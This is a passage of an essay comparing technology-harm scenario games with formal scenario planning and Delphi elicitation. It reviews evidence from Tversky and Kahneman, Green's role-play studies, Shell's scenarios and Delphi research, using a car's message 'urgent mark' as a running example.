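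Another experiment comes closer to what players do. Students ranked the likelihood of several possible findings about a businessman under police investigation. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than that he was a drug addict. The share rose to 50% when the finding added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive has this effect when it is reasonable, fairly likely in itself, and not something people think of when they hear the outcome. A good "unfortunately" line has all three properties. For example, the manager who marks everything urgent makes Maria's crash easier to believe because nobody had thought of him.

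Some psychologists reply that people understand the word "probability" in several ways, so some of these answers may not be mistakes. The ambiguity can't explain every error, since Tversky and Kahneman's participants made the same one when they bet real money on rolls of a die. People make it much less often when they estimate numbers of cases. So instead of asking whether the story is likely, a facilitator could ask, "Of 100 companies whose staff drive this car, in how many would a manager abuse the urgent mark?"

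The 8% applies to only one story, however, and others could lead to the same harm. If ten independent stories each had an 8% chance and all ended with a driver missing a lorry, the chance that at least one comes true would be about 57%. Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios lead people to underrate failures that can happen in many individually unlikely ways. A team can therefore overestimate the chance of the story about Maria's manager and still underestimate the danger of reading messages aloud.

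### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

Just picturing an event can make people think it more likely, even if they add no causes for it. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes an experiment in which 97 students imagined the result of the 1976 US presidential election before it took place. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Gerald Ford winning. Carroll attributed this to people judging an event's likelihood by how easily it comes to mind. Imagining can also change what people do. In 1982, Gregory and colleagues found that homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe.

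In a scenario game, this distorts comparisons between harms. A harm that took up a whole round will seem more likely than one that stayed on somebody's private list, even if the two are equally probable. If a team wants estimates, its members should write them down before they play.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring experts' political forecasts, found a related problem with scenario exercises. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he described asking specialists to work through different ways a country's future might unfold, such as Quebec leaving Canada or staying. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100 percent. The more open-minded experts were more prone to this, apparently because they could see how almost any of the stories might happen.

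A product team can make the same mistake. Suppose it considers three futures for the urgent mark: hardly any managers abuse it, some do, or so many do that the carmaker withdraws it. After hearing a vivid story about each, the players might put the chances at 50%, 60% and 40%, a total of 150%. Dividing each figure by 1.5 gives 33%, 40% and 27%, which add up to 100%. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* reports that the average error in analysts' probabilities fell by 61% when researchers made each analyst's figures consistent in a similar way, then combined them across analysts. But the division shrinks all three figures by the same proportion, so it can't correct for a good storyteller inflating one more than the others.

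### Role-plays that predicted real decisions

Some games do predict what happens. In 1999, the New Zealand government split up part of its electricity industry. To learn how the new competitors would behave, the managers of one generating company, Contact Energy, played the rival companies' managers in a series of trading simulations. The players behaved so differently from what the executives expected that the executives ignored the result. The company suffered for this, and one of the executives later told Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, that the exercise had "already foretold the future".

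Green tested whether this was luck. His *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002) compared three ways of predicting how six real conflicts had ended. Role-players were right 64% of the time, experts in game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choices) 37%, and people who read the material and used their own judgement 28%. His *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005) dropped one conflict, in which the other side never took part, and added three.

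The role-players were mostly university students with no special knowledge of the disputes. In the sessions Green ran, each student received one role and read a description that usually disguised the people and organisations. The students then negotiated in groups, typically for half an hour to an hour, and picked their group's decision from a list of possible outcomes. People using other methods chose from the same list. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

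| Conflict | Random choice | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government, over financial support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and team owners, over pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| A manufacturer that wanted to sell appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| A takeover bid for a US telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
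| Managers at British Steel, over buying new plant | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee and her employer, over her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria, over the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses and hospital management, over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play did best in all eight conflicts. The most common role-play result was right in seven of them, compared with three for the game theorists. In other work, Green found that experts who used no formal method were also right only about a third of the time. When Green asked 77 people with an interest in conflict how often each group would be right, their median answers favored the game theorists, at 50% compared with 40% for role-players.

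Other researchers suggested that Green had chosen conflicts that did not suit game theory. He therefore picked the three new ones to match types that game theorists had tried to predict before. The theorists did better on those, at 39%, but role-players scored 63%. Green acknowledges that the theorists may not have built formal models, so he may have tested their intuition more than their theory. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argued that the flaws in the first study favoured the game theorists, so the real advantage of role-play would be larger. But Armstrong was not neutral, because he had collected much of the role-play data himself.

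Other weaknesses matter more to anyone who wants to use the method. Eight conflicts is a small sample. For six of them, somebody wrote the list of outcomes after the conflict ended, when it was easy to include the right answer. For three, most of the five people who later rated the lists thought no option fully matched what had happened. All the forecasters saw the same lists, so these flaws don't explain why role-play beat the other methods, but they make it harder to say how often role-play would be right about an ongoing conflict.

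Harms from technology are even harder to predict. In each of Green's conflicts, a few known parties were already arguing about one decision, and a handful of people could represent them. A role-play might well predict whether a carmaker, a teachers' union and an employers' association would agree on who may use the urgent mark. It could not predict how many of 10,000 managers would abuse the mark, because that depends on thousands of separate choices and on habits that don't exist yet. Players also can't act out how often a sensor fails in fog. In Intelligence Rising, the role-play about competing AI powers, the designers had to decide how fast the technology would advance. Nobody can list all the outcomes of a new product in advance, and people play these games to find the missing ones.

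When a harm depends on a decision by a few people, a team can use Green's procedure, giving the same roles to several separate groups and counting how often each result comes up. The most common result deserves attention, but the count is not a probability. For example, only four of 14 role-plays ended the way the Dutch artists' dispute actually did.

### The game that had a pandemic in it

In autumn 2008, the Institute for the Future, a research organisation in California, ran Superstruct, an online game set in 2019. In the game's story, a supercomputer had calculated that humanity might collapse by 2042. According to the Institute for the Future's *SUPERSTRUCT*, more than 7,000 people took part. They described their own lives in this future through blogs, videos and invented news reports, and produced over 1,000 stories. The game presented them with five "super-threats", including a respiratory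 disease pandemic.

Covid-19 made the game famous. Leigh Bureau, the game designer Jane McGonigal's speakers' agency, advertises that Superstruct and a later game "predicted" a respiratory pandemic in 2020, and calls the forecasts "shockingly accurate". McGonigal describes the work more carefully in Behavioral Scientist's *The Craft of Forecasting Our Possible Futures*, where she says the aim is to consider many possible futures rather than predict a single one. Jamais Cascio, another of the game's directors, compared it to a wind tunnel for testing strategies, according to Discover's *Forecasting the Future May Be a Matter of Fun and Games*.

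The players didn't predict the pandemic, because the designers had put it into the game before anyone started playing. The Institute took the threats from its own research and exaggerated them a little. A pandemic was an obvious choice because influenza pandemics had broken out in 1918, 1957 and 1968, about one every 30 years, so the chance of another within a decade was already roughly 30%. One began the next year, when H1N1 flu spread around the world and killed more than 100,000 people, according to the estimate in Scientific American's *Two Decades of Pandemic War Games Failed to Account for Donald Trump*.

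The game would also have looked right if any of its four other threats had come true. *My story, Part 1* (Center for the Future of Museums, 2019) lists these as malicious hacking, food shortages, climate refugees and struggles over energy. If each of the five threats had an independent 30% chance of coming true, there would be an 83% chance that at least one did. Almost any list of five serious threats would therefore probably have included one that looked like a successful prediction.

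The details match less well. Superstruct Wiki, a fan-run archive, has the script of the video that introduced the disease. It was bacterial, chronic and incurable, and it hit tropical and subtropical cities hardest. Covid-19 is viral, most patients recovered within weeks, and some of the worst early outbreaks were in Wuhan, northern Italy and New York. The script also has private armies trying to quarantine an ethnic minority in Mombasa. Engadget's *Superthreats* (2008) describes another of the threats, in which the food supply chain had broken down and people were inventing new ways to feed themselves. Someone determined to find a match could point to the shortages in shops in 2020, but the supply chain held.

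People were already finding matches between the game and real events before Covid-19. In October 2019, the Center for the Future of Museums republished a diary that one of its staff had written as a player, noting that the day's headlines "echo many of the game's premises". The diarist takes in a family of scientists from Ecuador, signs certificates that they are free of the disease, digs up the whole yard for vegetables, and keeps rabbits and a fish tank in the basement. A reader after 2020 would notice the health certificates and forget details that didn't match, such as the fish tank.

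McGonigal's second game, Evoke, which she ran for the World Bank in 2010, came closer. *How to future-proof your life from pandemics and other threats* (Samuel, 2022) describes the game's scenario as a respiratory pandemic that starts in China in 2020. But SARS, another respiratory disease, had started in China only eight years before the game, and McGonigal usually sets her games ten years ahead.

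The players' statements about their own behaviour are more interesting, because the designers had not supplied them. Players most often said they would break a quarantine order to go to worship. They disliked wearing masks, and mothers worried about how they would work if schools closed. All three became real problems in 2020. But McGonigal described these successes after the pandemic had begun, and nobody seems to have published a count of how many of the players' other expectations were right. Researchers could take a random sample of the 1,000 Superstruct stories, list every claim about how people would behave, and mark each as right or wrong. They would also need a comparison group that answered the same questions without playing, because an ordinary survey might have predicted the trouble over church services just as well.

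For a game about climate migration, McGonigal asked players whether they intended to move, both before and after they spent time in the scenario. The first answers are probably the better forecast, since Carroll's experiment suggests that imagining a move would make it seem more likely.

### Cards that collect replies

The Institute for the Future later built a general platform for such games, the Foresight Engine. According to the Institute's *Collaborative Forecasting Games*, players watch a short video about a future and then post positive or critical ideas on cards of up to 140 characters. Other players reply with their own cards, forming chains, and the platform awards points for winning ideas. The Institute and the US Office of Naval Research developed a version called MMOWGLI, in which players turn the best ideas into plans of action.

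This resembles Fortunately/Unfortunately, but players don't follow a fixed order. Several people can answer the same card, so one remedy can lead to five different failures. Unlike the alternating game, it also shows how players feel about a technology, through the balance of positive and critical cards they freely choose.

A long chain of cards doesn't show how dangerous the technology is. It means that many people found a card worth answering, and people may prefer to answer surprising cards. Tversky and Kahneman's work also suggests that readers will overrate the likelihood of detailed chains. Players can bring in outside evidence by attaching what the Institute for the Future calls a signal, a link to something already happening that relates to the idea. For Maria's car, a player might attach a news story about people misusing a priority phone line. Unlike the scenario alone, the news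 story would show that such abuse occurs, but it wouldn't show how often.

### What to do with the stories

A group can often decide what to do about a harm without knowing exactly how likely it is. Suppose it would cost a carmaker €10,000 to limit the urgent mark to approved senders, and a crash caused by abuse of the mark would cost €5 million. If the limit works, it is worth paying for whenever the chance of such a crash is above 0.2%, so the players don't have to agree on whether the chance is 2% or 20%. They can set priorities by asking how bad each harm would be, how hard it would be to undo and how cheaply they could prevent it, and argue about likelihood only when the answer would change the decision.

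They can also choose warning signs. McGonigal gives the example of early 2020, when many people treated the outbreaks in Wuhan, Italy and New York as isolated events rather than signals. For the urgent mark, the carmaker would do better to track how often the car reads out any message in heavy traffic, since that number would rise whether the cause was a manager, a software fault or something nobody in the room had thought of. The more obvious sign, the share of each sender's messages that carry the mark, covers only the route the players imagined.

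Finally, a group can turn a line from the game into a question with a checkable answer. "Managers will abuse the urgent mark" won't work, because people will disagree about what counts as abuse. "Within a year of launch, will more than 5% of messages from employers carry the urgent mark, according to the cars' logs?" has a number, a date and a source. Each player writes down a probability, and a year later the team checks the answer. Tetlock and colleagues did this over a much longer period in *Long range subjective probability*, which scores forecasts about national borders and nuclear weapons that experts made in 1988 and 1997. The last of those questions could not be settled until 2022. A product team needs shorter deadlines, and its scribe has to keep the questions about harms that never happened, because without them nobody can tell whether the team's estimates were any good.

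## How do the games compare with formal scenario planning?

A company that builds refineries can't put trustworthy odds on events 20 years away, and neither can the players of a game. Formal scenario planning doesn't need those odds because it tests a plan against several contrasting futures without deciding which is most likely. Government agencies in the United States and France started doing this in the 1950s. By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, said they did it too, according to *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014).

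Scenario games differ from formal scenario planning largely because planners ask how changes in the world might affect their organisation, while players ask how a technology might affect people.

### Four futures for the urgent mark

The standard method, the scenario-axes technique, has roughly six steps. Suppose a carmaker applies it to the urgent mark in Maria's story.

1. The planners choose a decision and a date. The carmaker has to decide who may use the mark in cars it will sell from 2030.
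2. They list the forces outside the company that could affect the result, such as distraction laws, employers' expectations, insurers and self-driving technology.
3. They choose the two forces that matter most and are hardest to foresee, and cross them. If the carmaker picks the law and self-driving, with two outcomes for each, it has 2 × 2 = 4 worlds.
4. They name each world and write a story about it.
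5. They test every option in every world.
6. They choose warning signs that would show early which world is arriving.

| World | Law and driving | What happens to the urgent mark | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent cars | The law bans all but emergency messages, and people drive | It is the only legal way to reach a driver, so every sender wants it | A regulator proposes limits on speech in cars |
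| Open line | The law leaves messages alone, and people drive | Managers put it on everything, as in Maria's story | Insurers ask for message logs after crashes |
| Handover | The law bans all but emergency messages, and cars drive themselves on motorways | It interrupts people just as they take back the wheel | Crash reports mention messages during handovers |
| Rolling office | The law leaves messages alone, and cars drive themselves on motorways | Few people need it, because they work through the whole journey | Employers count commuting as working time |

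The carmaker might compare three designs. The first lets anyone use the mark, and people will abuse it in the Silent cars and Open line worlds. A fixed list of approved senders would prevent this, but in Silent cars the law might define an emergency sender differently, and every car already sold would then break the law. A list that the carmaker can change by software update works in all four worlds, so the planners can choose it without agreeing on which world will come.

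The idea of the manager came from a round of Fortunately/Unfortunately, and nothing in the two forces would have suggested it. But the players in that round assumed Maria would be driving, and none of them mentioned the law until they discussed who would be liable.

### What Shell saw coming

Pierre Wack, an economist who led the scenario team at the oil company Shell, would have found the carmaker's table too simple. In *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), he recalls making a similar one for Shell's French company in 1970. It crossed the supply of natural gas (large or small) with French policy on oil imports (liberalised or unchanged). The four combinations gave managers only "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting" strategies.

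Wack's remedy was to separate what is uncertain from what is already settled. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, people downstream can be almost sure of a flood within days, because its cause has already happened. Similarly, the carmaker knows that cars it sells in 2030 will still be on the road in the 2040s, whatever the law is by then, so any fault it can't correct remotely will last for years.

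Shell's first set of worldwide scenarios, in 1971, had four. One continued existing trends, and the others assumed much higher taxes in the oil-producing countries, slow economic growth, or a shift to coal and nuclear power. Each scenario was consistent and together they covered a wide range, but the top managers could not use them.

The planners then studied the oil-producing countries. Iran's reserves would start to shrink within about five years, which would give it a reason to raise prices and perhaps pump less. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so it would do better to leave oil in the ground. No country had both large reserves and a use for all the money, so none had a reason to meet the fast-growing demand from the West and Japan.

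In September 1972, Wack's team showed managers a family of scenarios in which a supply crisis arrived in 1975, when the producers were due to renegotiate prices. A second family described futures without a crisis, to show how much would have to go right. In the "three miracles" scenario, explorers found enough oil everywhere, every producer was happy to use up its reserves, and no war or accident ever required spare supplies. Shell's exploration staff gave a 30% chance of finding the necessary oil in any one region. With only three independent regions, the chance of finding it in all of them would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 3%.

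Players could use the same technique to question an easy "fortunately". The update that held Maria's messages would work only if the car recognised difficult driving, urgent news still got through, and owners of older cars installed it. If the scribe writes down these conditions, the group has a list of ways the remedy could fail.

The crisis came in the autumn of 1973, about two years earlier than expected, when Arab producers imposed an embargo. Wack says the team knew that prices would rise sharply, but not when, how far, or how the players would react. The team had also warned governments, without effect. Even inside Shell, no more than a third of the critical decision centres had acted on the 1972 scenarios. In a revised set in 1973, the team told managers more directly what to expect, including the loss of their drilling concessions and much slower growth in demand. The embargo convinced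 most of those who still doubted the scenarios.

Shell's researchers had foreseen the oil shortage before the company adopted scenarios. An earlier study looking ahead to the year 2000 had concluded that buyers would lose their power over the oil market. The scenarios mainly helped persuade managers of what the research had found. People who play a game without doing research have no such finding to pass on.

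Wack was describing his own work, 12 years after the crisis. strategy+business credits Shell's scenarios with alerting its directors to later shocks, including the 1986 collapse of the oil market and the fall of the Soviet Union, but also describes warnings the company ignored. Harvard Business Review (2013) says this style of planning was never really about prediction. On that view, it should be judged by whether people who use scenarios make better decisions, not by how many forecasts were correct.

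### Do scenarios improve decisions?

Supporters of scenario planning usually cite cases as evidence that it works. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi, 2016) mentions the delivery company UPS, which bought a chain of more than 3,500 shops in 2001 after a scenario about a deregulated world market persuaded its managers to invest in retail. It also mentions a credit union that depended on the energy company Enron but survived Enron's collapse because managers had considered a future without it. Companies that used scenarios and failed anyway are less likely to be cited.

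When Phadnis and colleagues looked for experiments on scenario planning in 2014, they found only three, all with students. Two had conflicting results on confidence. MBA students gave wider ranges for figures such as market share after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident. Psychology undergraduates became more confident than a control group in their forecasts of things like Chicago's murder rate. The third, *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013), tested 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. It also improved decisions more than conventional planning tools did, though the students rated the quality of their own decisions.

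Phadnis and colleagues then ran three one-day workshops with professionals, including owners of transport firms and government planners, helping US agencies choose freight projects for the next 30 years. Beforehand, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. In the morning, groups of 10 to 15 each worked through one scenario, divided 100 points among the projects and vetoed any they thought wasteful. In the afternoon, everyone saw all the scenarios and compared the votes.

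The experts changed 55% of their judgements in the first workshop and 70% in the second. Their average confidence in the second was 81.1% before and 81.4% after. Averages can stay this steady when rises and falls in confidence offset each other, as in the first workshop, where 51 judgements fell from the highest level of confidence and 50 rose to it. Scenarios therefore did not correct overconfidence, although their supporters claim this as one of their main benefits. Experts who were certain at the start changed only about a third of their judgements after working through a single scenario.

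The third workshop had a more encouraging result. In it, 27 experts chose among four ways of investing, from paying for specific projects at once to setting money aside for a type of infrastructure. The least flexible option's share of choices fell from 65% to 50%, and the second most flexible option's share rose from 12% to 23%.

There was no control group because the agencies needed every expert's advice. Some experts would have changed their answers a few days later even without seeing any scenarios, and nobody knows how many. The questionnaire also told the experts which options were more flexible, and after a day spent on uncertain futures they may have guessed which answer the organisers expected.

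The workshops also showed that a single scenario can strongly sway people. When experts changed their minds about a project that their group had found useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes were in the project's favour, compared with 47% for all projects. The comparison is partly circular, because the experts' own votes defined which projects were useful. Still, a team that plays only one story about the urgent mark should expect that story to sway its opinion of the mark, and playing several would be an easy protection.

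In the laboratory experiment in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, analysing several scenarios helped players of a business simulation abandon a strategy that had stopped working, but how much it helped depended on their earlier results. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes studies in which managers, executives and students received real but one-sided views of the business world before writing scenarios. These views could dramatically change the futures they wrote. Starting a game with a newspaper story about a crash would probably have a similar effect.

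Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, complain that most writers assert that scenario planning works but rarely offer robust evidence. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2022), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, call the need for evidence pressing. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, still write of scenario planning's "proven advantages". Experiments support only the narrower claim that scenarios change people's judgements and may make them prefer options they can adjust later, and none has shown that organisations do better in the long run by using scenarios.

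### Plans that managers ignore

Like the games, formal scenario planning can fail to influence decisions. Chermack and colleagues describe a study of 24 large Australian companies that had to report on climate scenarios. Many treated the work as "box-ticking", and only some could show that it had changed an investment or a business model.

They also describe a rejected scenario-planning effort at NASA's Johnson Space Center, which runs the agency's human spaceflight. In 2005, its new director asked for a 20-year strategy. A team chosen from outside the leadership wrote three futures, including one in which the centre linked NASA with private companies and foreign partners. The leaders rejected the team's work at a retreat in 2006, many because they thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. In 2020, SpaceX carried NASA astronauts to the International Space Station.

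The centre later formed alliances with industry and created the post of chief technologist. According to the study, the scenarios started that change, but its lead researcher had worked at NASA for more than three decades, and a commercial space industry was growing anyway. The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 studies and found that even well-made scenarios can fail if they contain irrelevant information, lack the support of key people, or have no firm place in the organisation. A game about an imaginary delivery robot can fail for the same reasons.

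### Who writes the future?

Shell's planners wrote scenarios for executives, while computing researchers mostly use them to hear from people outside the organisation. Of the 59 papers that Barnett and colleagues reviewed, 22 were about people's needs, ten were about threats, 12 helped marginalised groups to imagine technology for themselves, ten tried to provoke ethical reflection, and five explored reactions to new devices. None of these five purposes is to test an organisation's strategy.

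Barnett and colleagues also sorted the papers by how much power the participants had.

| Level | What participants could do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | Rank the scenarios, comment on them or choose from set options | 21 |
| Include | Alter what the researchers had proposed | 13 |
| Collaborate | Help to create the scenarios, with less authority than the researchers | 17 |
| Own | Lead the work and decide the outcome | 5 |
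| No participation | Nothing, since the researchers wrote and judged the scenarios alone | 3 |

Non-experts wrote or judged the scenarios in 64% of the papers. In 19 of the 21 papers that only consulted non-experts, experts had written every scenario. People who rank scenarios written by others can say that a harm is serious but have little chance to add one that is missing. In the five papers with the highest level of participation, non-experts wrote all the scenarios. In one of these, members of the ovaHimba, an indigenous people of Namibia and Angola, walked through their communities together and discussed which green technologies they wanted.

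By this scale, most scenario games score low, because the players speak for the people affected without asking them.

The ten papers on threats also came late. They followed the technologies in the news, covering smart homes in 2019, virtual and augmented reality in 2022 and 2023, and AI in 2024, when chatbots were already in wide use. However, the review counts only full papers in one computing library, so it may miss the earliest attempts to find a technology's harms. *What Could Go Wrong?* and the 2021 workshop on talking to cars both first appeared as workshop proposals, which the review leaves out.

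### What the extra work buys

The freight workshops needed far more preparation than a game. Phadnis and colleagues began with a symposium at which specialists spoke to a few dozen managers, who listed the forces that would shape American transport. The researchers turned these into 12 short scenarios, then used the managers' comments and an industry survey to build the final four. Each had a 12-page brochure and a five-minute video of a news broadcast dated 2 November 2037. At the workshop, 10 to 15 experts spent an eight-hour day on each scenario, which is about 80 to 120 person-hours per scenario before counting preparation. A round of Fortunately/Unfortunately takes less than one person-hour.

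| | Scenario games | Formal scenario planning |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | One product and the people around it | Everything outside an organisation that could affect it |
| Time and cost | Usually an hour or two, with few materials | Research beforehand, then a day or more with many experts |
| Research needed | Usually none beyond a deck of cards | A study of the forces and the main actors |
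| Who takes part | A product team, a class or a conference group | Planners, executives and invited experts |
| Consistency | Each line answers the last, and jokes are welcome | Each story has to hold together from start to finish |
| Use in decisions | No published case of a changed product | Several reported cases, and many of neglect |

Intelligence Rising falls between the other games and formal scenario planning. It covers rivalry among whole countries and its designers did research, but its players still invent the story.

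Requiring consistency can rule out useful ideas. A planner would reject a swarm of locusts because it fits none of the four worlds, and would also lose the wet snow that the locusts bring to mind. But a story that contradicts itself can't be used to test a strategy, because any option can look good in it. Teams looking for unfamiliar harms can therefore tolerate inconsistent stories, and should make them consistent only when they have a design to choose.

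### Games that borrow from planning

Two recent games try to keep some of the structure of scenario planning at a fraction of the cost. Global Pulse, an innovation team under the UN Secretary-General, developed FutureCast with the Copia Institute, a think tank, and Leveraged Play, the game designer Randy Lubin's company. Techdirt's *Announcing FutureCast*, written by the game's makers, explains that FutureCast lets the players decide what the challenges are, whereas in traditional planning the people who write the scenarios decide.

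The organisers write a brief background scenario for each of about three periods. Each group receives the background and a prompt about an event in it, and describes the event. It then passes its sheet to another group, which answers a second prompt. In a game about an election, the first group invented a policy change that had excited people, and the next had to name an "unexpected consequence" of it.

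For Maria's car, the background might be that most new cars read messages aloud, and the first prompt might ask for a new feature that parents love. One group writes "schools can mark messages as urgent", and the next group looks for the consequence. The second group has no reason to protect the feature because it didn't invent it. Handing over sheets also lets several groups work at once, so players wait less than in a spoken round. The UN has used the game several times in one country to explore hopes and fears about elections. According to Techdirt, the UN found the game a powerful tool, but the announcement doesn't include a count of what players found or a comparison with a survey or an ordinary discussion.

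The other game comes from the Bavarian Foresight-Institute and armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement office. It uses cards for 11 technology trends, such as quantum technologies, and 14 "megatrends", such as climate change. *How interactive 'Scenario Game' helps navigate uncertainty and develop foresight*, by institute members Schwarz and Kleine, explains that scenario planning takes too much time for many organisations. The cards replace some of the research, since an accompanying report describes each trend.

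armasuisse's *AnticipaTech Scenario Game*, the user guide, sets eight tasks for teams of three to six. On a large printed sheet, or canvas, a team chooses an industry, a time horizon and two or three trends, writes a scenario that combines them, and lists what it would mean for the industry. On a second canvas, the team decides which of four archetypes its scenario resembles: continued growth, collapse, discipline (a steady state built on sustainability) or transformation. It then works out how the scenario would unfold in the other three.

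Suppose a team of carmakers draws "data science and AI" and "changing nature of work", and writes a story of continued growth in which commuters answer messages in their cars all the way to the office. In a collapse, drivers might receive so many urgent messages that they switch the system off and miss a real emergency. Under discipline, the law might allow each sender one urgent message a day. In a transformation, people might stop commuting and no longer need the car. The archetypes keep a team from settling on the first future it thinks of, which is also the main benefit of the four crossed worlds in formal scenario planning.

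The short version lasts 90 minutes and allows 15 for the three remaining archetypes. Five minutes each is enough for a headline and a few bullet points. The deck offers 154 pairs of one technology trend and one megatrend (11 × 14), but in this version the facilitator chooses the cards beforehand, and the choice can steer the result much as the one-sided briefings did. The full version takes half a day to a day and lets the players choose the cards. armasuisse concedes that the game "cannot replace the analytical rigour" of full scenario planning. The published evidence for the game consists of comments from participants, who called it "insightful, engaging, and fun".

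Like Shell's scenarios, this game deals with consequences for the organisation's products, operations, strategy and risks. Players would record a harm to Maria on the canvas only if it also hurt the carmaker. A facilitator could correct that by adding a second heading for consequences to people who neither make nor buy the product.

A team can also combine the methods itself. After drawing its two-by-two, it could have a different group start a round of Fortunately/Unfortunately from each of the four worlds, then compare the boards an hour later. A harm that appears in all four worlds deserves attention first, because the carmaker would face it whatever the law is and whoever is driving. The team can write a harm that appears in only one world beside that world's warning sign and come back to it if the sign appears.

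## How do the games compare with Delphi and other expert elicitation?

Players and scenario planners can both work without making numerical estimates, but some decisions need them. An insurer that covers cars with the urgent mark, for example, has to assume some rate of abuse. Expert elicitation is the general name for structured ways of getting such estimates from people who know a subject, and Delphi is the best known of them.

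### Counting bombs by questionnaire

Delphi was developed at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, wanted the most reliable consensus they could get from a group of experts. They sent the experts a series of questionnaires and told them between rounds how the group had answered.

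heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* describes an exercise in which seven experts, including four economists and an electronics engineer, estimated how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Their first answers ran from 50 to 5,000, and their final answers from 167 to 360. The highest answer went from 100 times the lowest to about twice the lowest, but nobody knows which expert was closest.

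Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, list four features that make a procedure a Delphi, and Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, explains the reasons for most of them:

1. Panellists answer anonymously, so the person who talks most can't sway the rest.
2. They answer the same questions over several rounds, and can change their minds without losing face.
3. A facilitator controls the feedback between rounds, which keeps out the part of any discussion that serves people's own interests.
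4. The group's answer is a median or an average of the last round. Everyone's opinion counts, and nobody has to give in.

In the open first round of a classical Delphi, panellists name the issues that matter, and the facilitator turns these into a questionnaire. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a process with four questionnaires. Anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half of the group's answers has to defend it or reconsider.

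### Seven experts on the urgent mark

A carmaker might ask seven experts, "Of 100 companies whose staff drive this car, how many will have a manager who abuses the urgent mark within a year?"

| Expert | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round one | 2 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Round two | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 40 | 10 |

In the second round, the gap between the highest and lowest answers shrinks from 58 to 35, and the range of the middle half narrows from 5–30 to 8–20. The median is still 10, but an executive who saw only the second round would probably trust it more.

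If the true figure is 30, the median was 20 too low in both rounds. Expert F's first estimate was exactly right, but F then moved towards the others. The average also got worse, falling from about 19 to about 15. If the true figure is 10, the median was right from the start and the second round only made the group look more certain. The carmaker can't tell from the estimates which case it is in, because experts can move closer together without becoming more accurate.

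F's best response depends on why the others disagree. Perhaps G once ran the dispatch desk at a courier firm where every job was urgent. That experience might be more useful to F than the six other numbers, but a summary giving only the median and the middle half would hide it. In 1996, Rowe and Wright compared panellists who received the group's averages, its reasons or no feedback. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often, but their accuracy improved most. In *Improving the Delphi process* (2011), Bolger and Wright likewise advise organisers to collect detailed reasoning and use it as feedback.

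In RAND's 1968 experiments, Dalkey measured how far agreement can mislead. Students answered questions such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965, and their answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. On individual questions, the spread of answers had a correlation of only 0.26 with the size of the group's error, where 1 would be a perfect match. When he averaged over many questions, a wider spread did go with a larger error. The errors were also larger than chance would produce, so the students must have shared some mistaken beliefs. Further rounds can't be relied on to remove a mistake that nearly everyone on the panel shares.

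### Twelve studies to two

The evidence on accuracy favours Delphi, though less strongly than is usually claimed. In the studies reviewed in Rowe and Wright's *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), Delphi groups did better than the average of individuals' separate answers in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties.

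Details in Rowe and Wright's 2001 chapter weaken the first score. Only five of the 12 studies reported significant gains from round to round, and two of those may have analysed the same data. In the other seven, Delphi was better more often than not or only under some conditions. In one, panels of computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions about their own field and less accurate on others.

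Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, reduced the count of studies favoring Delphi over talking groups from five to three, with one against, because two of the five had not measured the accuracy of numerical estimates. One of the original five, by Van de Ven and Delbecq in 1974, was about generating ideas. It provides little evidence about forecasting, but its task is closer than the others to what scenario players do, and its result matches the brainstorming experiments in which people who wrote alone outdid people who talked.

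Graefe and Armstrong then ran their own comparison of four methods with 227 students in 44 groups, 11 per method. Each group had an hour to estimate ten percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 or over in 2000. Some groups met and talked. Others estimated alone, talked, and estimated alone again. A third set did a two-round Delphi on computers. The rest used a prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay out according to the right answer.

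| Method | Average error, in percentage points | How participants rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.6 | Most confidence in the answers, but the most disagreement |
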